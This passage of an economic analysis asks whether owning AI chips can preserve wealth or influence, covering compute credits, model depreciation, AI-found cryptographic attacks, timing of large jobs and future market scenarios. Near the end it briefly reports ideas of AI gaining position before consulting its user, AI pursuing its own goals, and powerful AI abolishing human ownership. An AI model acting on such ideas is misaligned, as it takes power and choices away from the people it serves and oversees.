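The credit for a share of capacity is by far the best for its holder, which is why a provider is unlikely to sell it for $3,000. If the holder doesn't pay for the growth in capacity from the Numerical Wind Tunnel to El Capitan, the provider's investors or other customers must, so they would want a much higher initial price or a cap on the claim.

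The example also assumes that the customer picked the right provider, but the Numerical Wind Tunnel and El Capitan have different owners in different countries. Cray Computer Corporation went bankrupt in March 1995 even though its founder, Seymour Cray, was a famous supercomputer designer. A customer who holds a share of a provider's capacity is left with a fixed amount of computing if the provider stops growing, and becomes one of its creditors if it fails.

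### Universal basic compute

In May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested on the *All-In* podcast that people might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Each person would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future model, which he called GPT-7, and could use that share, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

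A slice is a share of the provider's machines, so its holder would receive more computing time as the provider grew. This is its main advantage over a fixed cash payment. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, the computing time from a slice would grow with the economy, while a payment of $1,000 a month would grow only if governments kept raising it.

The amounts would be tiny at first. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would give each person just under two H100-hours a year, worth about $5 at October 2026 rents. All the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of September 2025 would give each person about 18 H100-hours a year, worth $50.

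The usual objection to giving people computing time is that they have to pay for food and housing in money. Most recipients would sell their share, so their income would rise and fall with the rental market. H100 contract rents fell by nearly half between early 2023 and October 2025, which would be a severe cut to a basic income. If billions of people sold at once, they would also push the price down. A government could instead tax the providers and pay people in cash, so that they wouldn't have to sell anything.

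A second objection is that the provider would decide which machines count, when a model retires and what people may do with their computing time. A slice of GPT-7 might be worth little once GPT-8 arrived, unless the claim moved to each new model automatically. A legal right to a percentage of all the provider's capacity would be much stronger than what Altman casually described, but it would still cover only one provider. People in other countries would also need permission from the provider's government to use or sell their share.

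### The forms compared

The table assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper and the world's total keeps growing.

| Form | Work | Buying power | Share of the world's compute | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Almost all kept, but unused hours are lost | Follows resale prices, with no rent | Falls as fast as the total grows | Obsolescence, or no power when needed |
| Contract for future GPU-hours | Fixed for the period of the contract | Follows rents | Falls as fast as the total grows | Supplier fails or delivers late |
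| Cash-settled futures | None secured, only its cost | Gains if rents rise, loses if they fall | None secured | No machines to rent |
| Credit fixed in dollars | Grows as compute gets cheaper | Fixed in dollars, so inflation erodes it | Falls as fast as world spending on compute grows | Inflation, or the provider fails |
| Credit fixed in computing time | Fixed | Falls as compute gets cheaper | Falls as fast as the total grows | The quantity becomes trivial |
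| Credit fixed as a share of capacity | Grows with the provider | Grows if capacity rises faster than rents fall | Kept only if the provider grows as fast as the world | The provider falls behind or changes the terms |

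## Turning computing time into something that lasts

Chip owners can't store computing time, but they can use it now and keep what it produces. The most obvious product is a trained model. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't wear out, and copies cost almost nothing to keep. A model from 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did at launch. But it still needs chips to run, so keeping the weights is not a substitute for storing computing time. The owner can also earn money from the model only while customers prefer it to newer ones.

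### How fast customers leave a model

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how long that preference lasts. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every AI company. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 companies between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version is a specific set of weights with its own release date, name and price, so an updated model counts as a new version even if it keeps the family name.

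The researchers multiplied each version's tokens by its posted prices to get its weekly revenue, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions to get its share. They counted from four weeks after launch, when customers had had time to adopt the version. Their main results cover frontier versions, those in the most capable tenth of everything on sale at their release.

The median frontier version lost half its revenue share in 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks and 96% in a year. Companies still served versions for a median of 16 months. They typically announced a version's retirement after 11 months, when it had 2.5% of its peak share left and had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace.

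Zhang and colleagues state most of their rates in log points, which measure continuous decline. A loss of x log points a year leaves e^(−x) of the starting amount, so

yearly loss = 1 − e^(−x)

Their central estimate is that a frontier version's share falls by 3.2 log points a year, a loss of 96%. Their other methods give 2.4 to 3.6 log points, or losses of 91% to 97%. A version that loses 91% keeps 9% of its share, three times as much as one that loses 97%.

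### Why the share falls

Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. A company's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between versions from the same company. Price cuts had almost no effect, because companies rarely change a version's price after launch.

The breakdown of the loss assumes that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices have constant appeal, so if they all lose share, the cause must be better alternatives. The part of the loss attributed to rivals stays between 76% and 90% for any age cutoff from 12 to 45 weeks, but falls to 53% at 52 weeks. The estimate also comes from only 28 frontier versions, those still on sale a year after launch.

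Individual model versions can have different histories. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. When Anthropic released its successor, it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks. Rivals also released comparable models in those weeks.

A formula links the decline to rivals' progress. Suppose that buyers choose among models by capability and that prices are equal. Version i then gets the share

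s = e^(θk) ÷ (the sum of e^(θk) over everything on sale)

Here k is a model's capability, measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and θ is how strongly buyers respond to it. The estimate of θ is 2.74, so one extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen.

Version i's own capability never changes, so the top of the fraction stays the same while better models make the bottom larger. If all the alternatives improve by g standard deviations a year, then

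yearly loss of share in log points = θ × (1 − s) × g

The best available model improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version held 1.6% of the market in its first year. That gives a predicted loss of market share of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 log points, or 94%, a year. Frontier versions actually lost 2.56 log points, or 92%, of their share to other products.

The researchers also tested the formula on twelve kinds of use. Here are five, with the weekly rates converted to yearly losses in a version's share of the tokens for that use.

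| Use | Measured yearly loss | Predicted yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99% | 95% |
| Technology | 92% | 89% |
| Legal | 80% | 75% |
| Role-play | 71% | 86% |
| Translation | None | 81% |

The formula works well on average over the twelve uses but not for every one. Programmers move to a better model within weeks. For translation, people often keep adopting a model through most of its first year, perhaps because older models already translate well enough. A model therefore lasts longer in work where extra capability matters less.

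### Share and dollars

Frontier versions lost far less revenue than share. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could lose nine tenths of its share and still earn roughly what it had before. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less. Defining the frontier instead as the top tenth of each week's new releases gives a fall of 39%.

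However, OpenRouter grew unusually fast. Over a year, OpenAI's total revenue grew about threefold and Anthropic's about four and a half times. If the market had grown at those rates, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, so the 96% is best read as the rate for customers who can easily switch models. They can switch by changing one line of text, and large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere. Those companies probably switch more slowly, since they have to test a new model in their own systems first. The data also excludes the AI companies' own apps, but these usually move everyone to the new model on release day, so an old version probably loses users there at least as fast as on OpenRouter.

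### Training a model compared with renting out the chips

Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Renting them out at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour per chip would bring in about $59 million. An owner who trains a model instead has to earn that $59 million back quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a gross margin of 60%, a model version repays its cost only if its annualized revenue reaches about 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost within a month of launch, or $154 million to $183 million a year in this example.

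Few versions get that far. In the median week, ten versions took 88% of all paid revenue on OpenRouter. Training costs could be estimated for ten versions, mostly with low confidence. At the same margin, their lifetime earnings ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of the final training run, with a median of 2.6 times.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing as on the final training runs of the models they released that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably did not recover GPT-5's development cost in the four months that GPT-5 was its leading product.

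An owner who trains a model for private use doesn't need customers, and the model will go on doing the same job. But the price of buying the same capability from someone else has fallen by about 71% a year. At that pace, it would cost 2.4% of its original price after three years. A free substitute may appear even sooner. By May 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was 0.39 standard deviations behind the best model overall, or about four and a half months of progress. Private weights keep a special value mainly when nobody else can train an equivalent, for example because the training data is confidential.

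### Know-how

Developing a model also leaves a company with data, training methods, software and partly trained models that it can use to develop the next one. Zhang and colleagues treat these together as a separate asset and estimate that it loses 39% to 50% of its value each year (0.5 to 0.7 log points).

They measured it indirectly, from 47 occasions when a company's own release moved it well ahead of the average of the five leading developers. The typical gain was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release, and it shrank to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. The statistical uncertainty is large. One version of the estimate is a decline of 0.74 log points a year, with a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42, which is equivalent to losing between 16% and 76% of the gain each year.

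A more serious limitation for someone who wants to store compute is that these companies kept releasing models, and their know-how held its value because they kept putting computing time into it. If a leading developer with 27% of the market stopped releasing models, its loss under the formula would be 2.07 log points, or 87%, in the first year. So know-how helps an owner who keeps releasing models, but it won't hold its value for ten years while the owner decides what to do.

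If a company's spending on new versions grows by 0.5 to 1.0 log points a year, 76% to 86% of that spending only replaces value that existing versions are losing. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research computing in 2025, but no company publishes how it divides such spending between versions and know-how. If all of it went into versions, $6.8 billion offset their loss of value. If nine tenths went into know-how that lasts about as long as the estimates suggest, $4.2 billion offset losses.

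### Models compared with chips

According to Zhang and colleagues, a version loses value about ten times as fast as the servers that run it, measured in log points. They take the servers' useful lives from company accounts, and those figures are forecasts. Market rents are a better comparison, though the answer depends heavily on what the owner counts.

| | Frontier model version | Know-how of a developer that keeps releasing | AI chip |
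|---|---|---|---|
| Income, compared with a model or chip one year newer on the same day | 86% to 95% lower | – | 12% to 26% lower |
| Share lost in a year | 91% to 97% of marketplace revenue | 39% to 50% of its lead | 60% of the world's compute |
| Change in dollar income over a year | −8% to −78% | No measurable fall | Usually −10% to −30%, but a rise in 2026 |

The first row supports the tenfold figure. An old chip can still sell nearly every hour it runs, at a discount, while an old model keeps its price and loses its customers. (The 86% comes from versions of all kinds, and the 95% from frontier versions.)

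Measured in dollars, the depreciation ranges for models and chips overlap. A popular model in a fast-growing market can maintain its income better than a chip does, but a chip's income depends much less on which model succeeds. An owner who turns computing time into model weights therefore usually gets an asset that loses value faster than the chips used to train it.

### Discoveries

A mathematical proof or scientific result never becomes obsolete the way a model does. But that doesn't mean it keeps its value for whoever found it, as two results from 2026 with known costs show.

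The first is an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so recipients can check who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical grid, or lattice, that HAWK relies on. The symmetry cut the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as safe as its designers intended.

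The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. At October 2026 rental prices, the same money would have rented one H100 for about 36,500 hours, or four for a little over a year. The one researcher involved was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mainly helped the agents organise their work.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a workshop presentation (Saarinen, 2026). The knowledge that HAWK is weak will last, and it benefits everyone who might have used HAWK. Anthropic got credit for the discovery but can't charge anyone for knowing about it.

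Secrecy would not have helped for long. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, but may have known by then that an attack existed, which makes the search easier. But the newsletter Qtonic Quantum also reports that another researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack by a different mathematical route, described in a draft dated 17 July. Saarinen points out that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of Anthropic's attack well.

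A secret attack on HAWK would also have been worth little at first, because nobody was using the scheme yet. A criminal or spy agency would have had to wait for HAWK to come into use and hope that nobody else found the flaw in the meantime.

The second result concerns AES, the most widely used way to encrypt data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers test its safety by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Again for about $100,000, Claude found an attack on the seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind. The attack is still far too slow to use and doesn't threaten the full cipher.

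Claude needed about a week to develop the AES attack, but two researchers spent nearly a month checking it. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because the researchers could run it and confirm that it recovered a secret key. Computing time therefore turns into reliable discoveries only as fast as someone can check them, and Anthropic expects checking to become a bottleneck for cryptography as a whole.

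The reward for a discovery can also expire before anyone makes it. Saarinen's experiments with AI led to a method that recovered the secret keys in five puzzles set by the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Recovering one of the keys took about six minutes on a laptop. The institute had offered prizes for such solutions, but the contest ended in 2024. Saarinen reckons that his solutions would have been worth $50,000 two years earlier.

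A company can keep an advantage for longer if it uses a discovery inside a product or patents it, but the advantage still fades. According to Zhang and colleagues, US government statisticians assume that the value of research to the businesses that pay for it falls by 10% to 40% a year, depending on the industry. That is similar to the usual fall in chip rents. Those rates come from a time when rivals had to rediscover things without AI. If several companies can use equally good AI models on the same problem, a secret will probably not last as long as it used to.

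An owner who cares about the result itself, such as a foundation that wants a new vaccine or a safer encryption standard, loses nothing when others use it. For that owner, a discovery may be the most durable thing that computing time can produce. But the owner has to choose the problem now and can't later exchange the answer for something else.

### Selling the time

An owner who wants to keep that choice open can rent out the chips and buy other assets with the income. The owner then only has to worry about how long the new assets last.

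At $2.74 an hour, an H100 earns about $16,000 a year after running costs if customers rent it 80% of the time. The table shows how the value of one year's income would change over ten years if invested at three assumed rates of return, all after inflation. The last two columns show how that value changes as a share of the whole economy.

| What the owner buys | Yearly return | Value after 10 years | Economy grows 3% a year | Economy grows 10% a year |
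|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (keeps cash) | −3% | $11,800 | −45% | −72% |
| Safe bonds | 1% | $17,700 | −18% | −57% |
| A broad range of company shares | 5% | $26,100 | +21% | −37% |

None of these assets loses value the way a model or a chip does. But if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, an asset with a fixed return will still end up worth a much smaller share of the world's resources. Company shares would probably do better than the last column indicates, because faster growth should also raise profits, though not necessarily at the companies the owner picked.

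The price the owner gets for the time matters as much as the choice of asset. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour, a year's income would have been about $8,800. Invested in company shares returning 5% a year, that would grow to about $14,300 in ten years, less than the $17,700 from selling at the higher rent and buying bonds. An owner can fix the rent in advance with a long contract, but in late 2026 that meant accepting less than half the short-term rate.

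An owner who expects to need compute again has a reason to buy assets tied to it, such as shares in chip makers or land with a power connection. In a shortage, these assets should gain value as compute becomes more expensive, while bonds would buy less of it. In a glut they would lose value, but the owner would need less money to buy the compute back. An owner who wants the money for other purposes is better off avoiding them, because a glut would cut both the chips' rent and the value of the savings.

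## Deciding when to use the computing time

Some large calculations finish sooner if they start later, because the same money will buy a faster computer. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when waiting helps and how long to wait before buying a machine. The paper is half a joke, but the mathematics is sound. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months.

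### How long a buyer should wait

Suppose a job would take N months on today's machine, and the speed that the budget buys doubles every D months. A buyer who waits s months and then runs the job finishes after

t = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two changes are equal:

(ln 2 ÷ D) × N × 2^(−s/D) = 1

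At that point the running time, N × 2^(−s/D), equals D ÷ ln 2, however big the job is. If today's machine could already finish the job in less time than that, waiting only causes delay. With D at 18 months, the threshold is 26 months. For a longer job, the best wait is

s = (D ÷ ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 ÷ D)

A buyer whose job would take 41.2 months if started today should wait one year. The job then takes 26 months on the new machine and finishes about three months earlier.

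Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same idea to AI models. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start later on better chips, but then has less time to use them. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* gives the best length for the run as 1 ÷ g, whatever the deadline, where g is the continuous rate of improvement. This is the same as D ÷ ln 2.

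| What improves | Rate | Longest job worth starting now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, as assumed in 1999 | Doubles every 18 months | 26 months |
| AI chips per dollar, long-run trend | 32% a year | 43 months |
| AI chips per dollar since 2023 | 49% a year | 30 months |
| AI chips and training software together | About fourfold a year | 8.6 months |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times cheaper a year | 5 to 7 months |

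The 49% rate comes from Epoch AI and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, so the threshold for chips alone could be from 24 to 39 months. Before adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45% and the threshold is 32 months.

Software progress greatly shortens the limit because its rate of improvement adds to that of hardware. *The longest training run* gives a limit of 3.55 years with hardware progress alone and 1.22 years with both. A later analysis by Epoch AI puts the combined limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of software progress, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Combined with hardware improvement of 49% a year, these estimates give a limit of seven to eight months.

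The last row of the table is for people who buy a model's answers instead of running their own chips. It uses the price declines that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports for frontier models.

All these thresholds assume steady progress, but AI chips have improved in bursts. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, which would give a threshold of 17 years, and then roughly 100% a year, which would shorten it to 17 months.

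The formula also assumes the buyer gets one machine and stays with it. A reader of *The longest training run* asked why companies wouldn't move a half-trained model to newer hardware. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, with some engineering effort. But it points out that waiting still has some value, because money spent on chips today can't buy better ones next year.

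### Why an owner's choice is different

In the 1999 calculation, the person who waits still has the money they would have spent on computers. Someone who already owns chips can delay a job, but can't save the unused computing time for later.

Suppose a job would take 60 months on today's hardware, and compute per dollar improves by 45% a year. A buyer finishes soonest by waiting 20 months to buy, which completes the job in month 52. A renter can start today and keep moving to better chips while paying the same rent every month. If the rent for a given amount of work falls as fast as the price of compute, the renter finishes in month 34.

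An owner of H100s who starts the job at once finishes in month 60. Leaving the chips idle for 20 months would only make that month 80. But the owner could rent them out for those 20 months instead. If the rent starts at $2.74 an hour and falls by 20% a year, each chip brings in about $21,500 after running costs. New systems would by then cost about $16,000 per H100-equivalent, so each old chip pays for another 1.3. The owner then runs the job on the enlarged fleet and finishes in month 46. (This ignores interest, tax and installation time.)

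The owner gains by delaying the job, as long as someone else uses the computing time in the meantime. People who disagree about whether compute can preserve influence for later use mostly disagree about how much the owner loses in that exchange.

### The case for using compute as it is produced

The investor Paul Kedrosky compared a data centre full of GPUs to "a warehouse full of bananas" in an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2025), *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*. He contrasted data centres with railways, canals and rural electrification, which stayed useful for decades after the spending booms that paid for them. He estimated that chips and other equipment make up 65% to 70% of a data centre's cost, so most of the money goes into the part that ages fastest.

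Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, notes that unfinished work can wait in a queue, but a provider can't save unused capacity from one hour for the next. On one public marketplace, demand in the busiest hour of the day is 2.6 times that in the quietest. A provider with enough chips for the busiest hour uses only 69% of its capacity on average and loses the rest.

Dilution makes the argument much stronger. The influence that compute gives its holder depends on how much they can calculate relative to everyone else. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a fixed holding's share falls to about 1% of its original level after five years. When that share is summed over all future time, 60% of the sum comes from the first year and 84% from the first two. On this view, someone who keeps chips while working out what they want will have lost nearly all of their influence by the time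 they decide, so they should act now with whatever understanding they have.

Wei Dai argues that some consequential decisions may have to be made early. This is also a reason to use computing time early, though it is unrelated to ageing chips.

### The case for reinvesting

A chip owner can preserve wealth even though no chip lasts, by selling each hour of computing time as it comes and putting the money into whatever machine is best at the time. A haulage company does the same when it uses its lorries' earnings to replace them as they wear out.

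*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, takes this argument furthest. It starts from the fact that capital has so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. This has limited how much richer savers can become than everyone else.

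Trammell and Patel argue that this limit disappears once machines can do all the work. Another robot is useful even if there is nobody to operate it, so returns stay high as capital accumulates. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved most of their income and invested it for the long run. Foundations that commit to spending slowly would also gain ground.

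They cite an estimate that GPUs depreciate by 30% a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general, and expect machines to age even faster as technology speeds up. They don't see this as a problem, because they think it will make capital easier to move. An investor with equal holdings in two countries can shift towards one of them by putting all new investment there. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, or after one year if it is 100%. Chip owners have a similar freedom, because they aren't committed to any choice of hardware for long.

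### Where each argument fails

Kedrosky's comparison is misleading in one respect, because a banana can be eaten only once, while a chip provides new computing hours every year. He also blames wear more than obsolescence for chips' loss of value, and likens chips used for training to a car driven in 24-hour races. Repair records don't support this, because operators that publish figures replace less than 1% of their GPUs a year.

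Computing time is lost if it isn't used, so somebody should use every hour. The owner doesn't have to know what the hours are for, because a tenant will pay to use them.

The perishable view is hardest to answer when the owner will need the compute back, because money can replace compute only if there is some to buy at that moment. GPU supply had run out by September 2026. In May, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) predicted in *AI Value Capture* that demand for the most advanced production lines at TSMC, which makes most AI chips, would exceed capacity in the second half of the year. Memory factories were already running above 90% of capacity. An owner who sold their chips and planned to buy compute back during a crisis could find none for sale.

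Whether the reinvestment view holds depends on what the owner wants to keep a share of. As the reinvestment condition showed, an owner who reinvests everything at late 2026 rents and system prices still loses share of the world's compute. But after wear and the falling price of compute, about 16 percentage points of the 54% return were left. Over three years at that rate, the owner's share of an economy growing by 5% a year in dollar terms would rise by about 40%, while their share of the world's compute would fall by about 70%. Both sides can therefore be right about the same owner. Trammell and Patel are concerned with shares of all wealth. However, returns this high may not last once the shortage ends.

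A deeper objection is that owners may fail to move into the new kinds of capital that matter. Beren's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans in an AI economy with Europe's landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and could have made the huge investments that industry needed, yet they lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years.

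Beren gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories, and new firms produced most of the growth. Even today, investors can't easily buy a stake in every new firm. Many successful new firms also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains. A chip owner who reinvests only in chips is like a landowner who spends the rent on more land.

Some readers objected that many aristocrats' heirs are still rich. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived, and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty.

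A better reply is that aligned AI would change the comparison. If aristocrats had owned 80% of the capital and 80% of the industrialists had worked loyally for them, the aristocrats would probably have kept most of their position. This is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. In a reply to Christiano, Rohin Shah thought that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and didn't fight among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would reach that situation.

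So the dispute depends heavily on how good the owner's advice is. Trammell and Patel assume that investors with equal budgets will eventually be able to buy equally good AI investment advice. Beren expects the people and AIs who build new industries to know more than those who fund them. Trammell and Patel partly concede this for small investors, who can rarely buy into private companies. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

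Neither side can assume that property rights will be secure. Trammell and Patel themselves think limiting inequality would take steep taxes on large fortunes, and one of Beren's readers thought very powerful AI would probably abolish human ownership if it disliked the results.

### Uses that keep the choice open

Christiano wants influence that its holder can direct later. In the replies, he says that a natural plan for an AI with an undecided user is to get into a good position first and ask the user afterwards. An undecided chip owner can likewise judge each use of computing time by how much influence it would leave them to direct once they decide.

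**Renting out** chips earns the owner money while letting them keep the hardware. Short contracts leave the owner more choice, because a five-year contract commits the computing time as well as fixing the price. Tenants can sometimes resell capacity they don't need. SF Compute, a marketplace for GPU time, says its customers recover about 25% of what they spend this way, which would reduce a price of $4.50 an hour to about $3.38. The company profits from these trades, and customers may recover less in a glut.

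Renting out compute while deciding how to use it still affects the world. In a shortage, the tenant may have no other source of compute, so the owner is helping with whatever the tenant is doing. An owner worried about unsafe AI, for example, might not want to rent to a careless developer at any price.

An undecided owner can also **keep a queue of useful jobs** and run them in hours that nobody rents. A chip that is busy 69% of the time has about 2,700 free hours a year. Those who have to buy computing time can get it at half price from the large AI providers if the work can wait up to a day. Zhu shows that this discount is about right when a provider has spare capacity and too large when it doesn't.

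Spending computing time on research can preserve or narrow the owner's options. Dai points out that, besides physical goods, resources include reputations, control of strategic locations and technologies that take a long time to develop. Better forecasting tools, methods for checking AI systems and research into which goals are worth having would all be useful to an owner with almost any goal. Searching for a particular vaccine may do more good, but the owner can't later convert the results to another use. Publishing results benefits everyone, so it does little to improve the owner's position relative to others.

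**Security** comes before most other uses, because an owner who loses control of the chips, money or models can no longer decide how to use them. Security measures also go out of date as attackers get better tools, so the owner has to keep spending on them.

Training a model for sale commits the owner to finding buyers at once, and probably to training a successor, because customers move on within months. The most serious commitment is handing resources to an AI system that turns out to have its own goals. Christiano worries that people will do this because it seems like a good idea at the time, and no later decision could reverse it.

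### Five futures

How well a holding of chips lasts depends on what happens to the rest of the market. The table shows the position after three years of an owner who starts with 1% of the world's compute in H100s and buys nothing more. Wear is 0.8% a year, 80% of hours are rented and running costs are $0.36 an hour. The growth rates and rents are assumptions chosen to show how each future works. A legal cap has two rows because limits on chips and limits on training have different effects.

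| Future | Growth of world compute per year | Work | Buying power: hourly rent and yearly income per H100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026, for comparison | – | 100% | $2.74, $16,000 | 1% |
| Rapid building continues | 2.5-fold | 98% | $1.40, $6,700 | 0.06% |
| Chip progress slows | 1.9-fold | 98% | $2.00, $10,900 | 0.14% |
| AI replaces skilled labour | 3-fold | 98% | $5.50, $35,400 | 0.04% |
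| Glut | 1.3-fold | 98%, if still worth running | $1.00, $3,900 | 0.44% |
| Legal cap on new chips | None | 98%, if the law allows their use | $4.10, $25,600 | 1% |
| Legal cap on training | 1.7-fold | 98%, but no large training runs | $1.90, $10,200 | 0.20% |

**If rapid building continues**, each generation will do the same work for less money and lower the rent on older chips. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a Rubin chip has to rent for about $4.92 an hour on a five-year contract to give its owner a normal return. That is $0.28 an hour per petaflop (a million billion 8-bit calculations a second), 60% less than for the previous generation, the GB300. At that rate, an H100, which delivers about two petaflops, would rent for about $0.55 an hour, barely above the $0.45 below which an owner with spare power should switch it off.

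The shortage has so far kept rents well above that level. But a lot of new capacity is coming. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI (2026), and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

**If chip progress slows**, old chips face weaker competition, so their rents fall more slowly and they stay in service longer. The table assumes that compute per dollar improves by 10% a year instead of 45%, while spending keeps growing at its present rate. Dilution slows less than chip progress does, because most of the growth in world compute comes from spending. The waiting threshold rises to more than ten years, so hardly any buyer would have reason to delay.

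**If AI replaces skilled labour**, an hour on a chip can do work that employers used to pay professionals to do. Tenants will then bid rents up towards the value of that work as long as chips are scarce. There were early signs of this in the first months of 2026. Nishball and colleagues describe AI agents completing tasks for a few dollars that had taken staff tens of hours. By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $44 billion, and H100 rents had risen along with demand.

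However, chip owners got only part of the gain. Nishball and colleagues found that AI laboratories were keeping most of it, with Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rising from 38% to over 70%. Trammell and Patel note that in the past, most of the profit from a new technology went to the owners of things used alongside it, which here would include chips. High rents also attract more building, so the owner's share falls fastest in the scenario where income is highest. If AI also learns to build chips and power stations, supply may eventually catch up and bring rents down again.

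**In a glut**, tenants' income grows more slowly than the supply of chips, and owners compete for the tenants who remain. The owner's income falls further than rent because running costs stay the same. In the table, a 64% drop in rent cuts the owner's income by 76%. The owner's share stays fairly steady because few people are buying new chips. Someone with cash could then buy compute cheaply, including from owners who had borrowed too much.

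Kedrosky expects something like this. In Metacast's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), he ranks the AI boom with the railway and optical-fibre bubbles. His host, Derek Thompson, had agreed with him but by March was having doubts, because businesses were adopting AI agents quickly and AI revenue was growing fast.

**A legal cap on new chips** would make existing ones scarce, much as limiting taxi licences raises their price. New chips would stop diluting the supply, and rents would probably rise. But a government willing to stop production might also license, restrict or take over existing chips. Governments increasingly treat compute as a matter of national strategy. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* reports, for instance, that China has included its compute network in the strategic infrastructure for its current five-year plan.

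**A legal cap on training** removes one source of demand for chips but doesn't reduce the supply. Owners would switch their training clusters to running finished models, which would lower rents across that market, including rents for old H100s. Existing models would keep their customers for longer because fewer better ones would appear, so owning a good model might be more profitable than owning the chips that trained it.

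Chips are the best asset to hold if AI replaces skilled labour or the law limits new chips, while cash is best if there is a glut of chips. An owner who can't tell which will happen has a reason to hold some of each. Trammell and Patel recommend something close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so balances growth against the risk of ruin.

As an invented example, suppose that chips, including the rent they earn, double an owner's money in a shortage and halve it in a glut, and that the two are equally likely. An owner with everything in chips who goes through one of each ends up with the original sum. An owner who keeps half in chips and half in cash, and rebalances in between, gains 50% in the shortage, loses 25% in the glut and ends up 12.5% ahead. Half is also the share to hold in chips under the Kelly rule, given these odds and returns.
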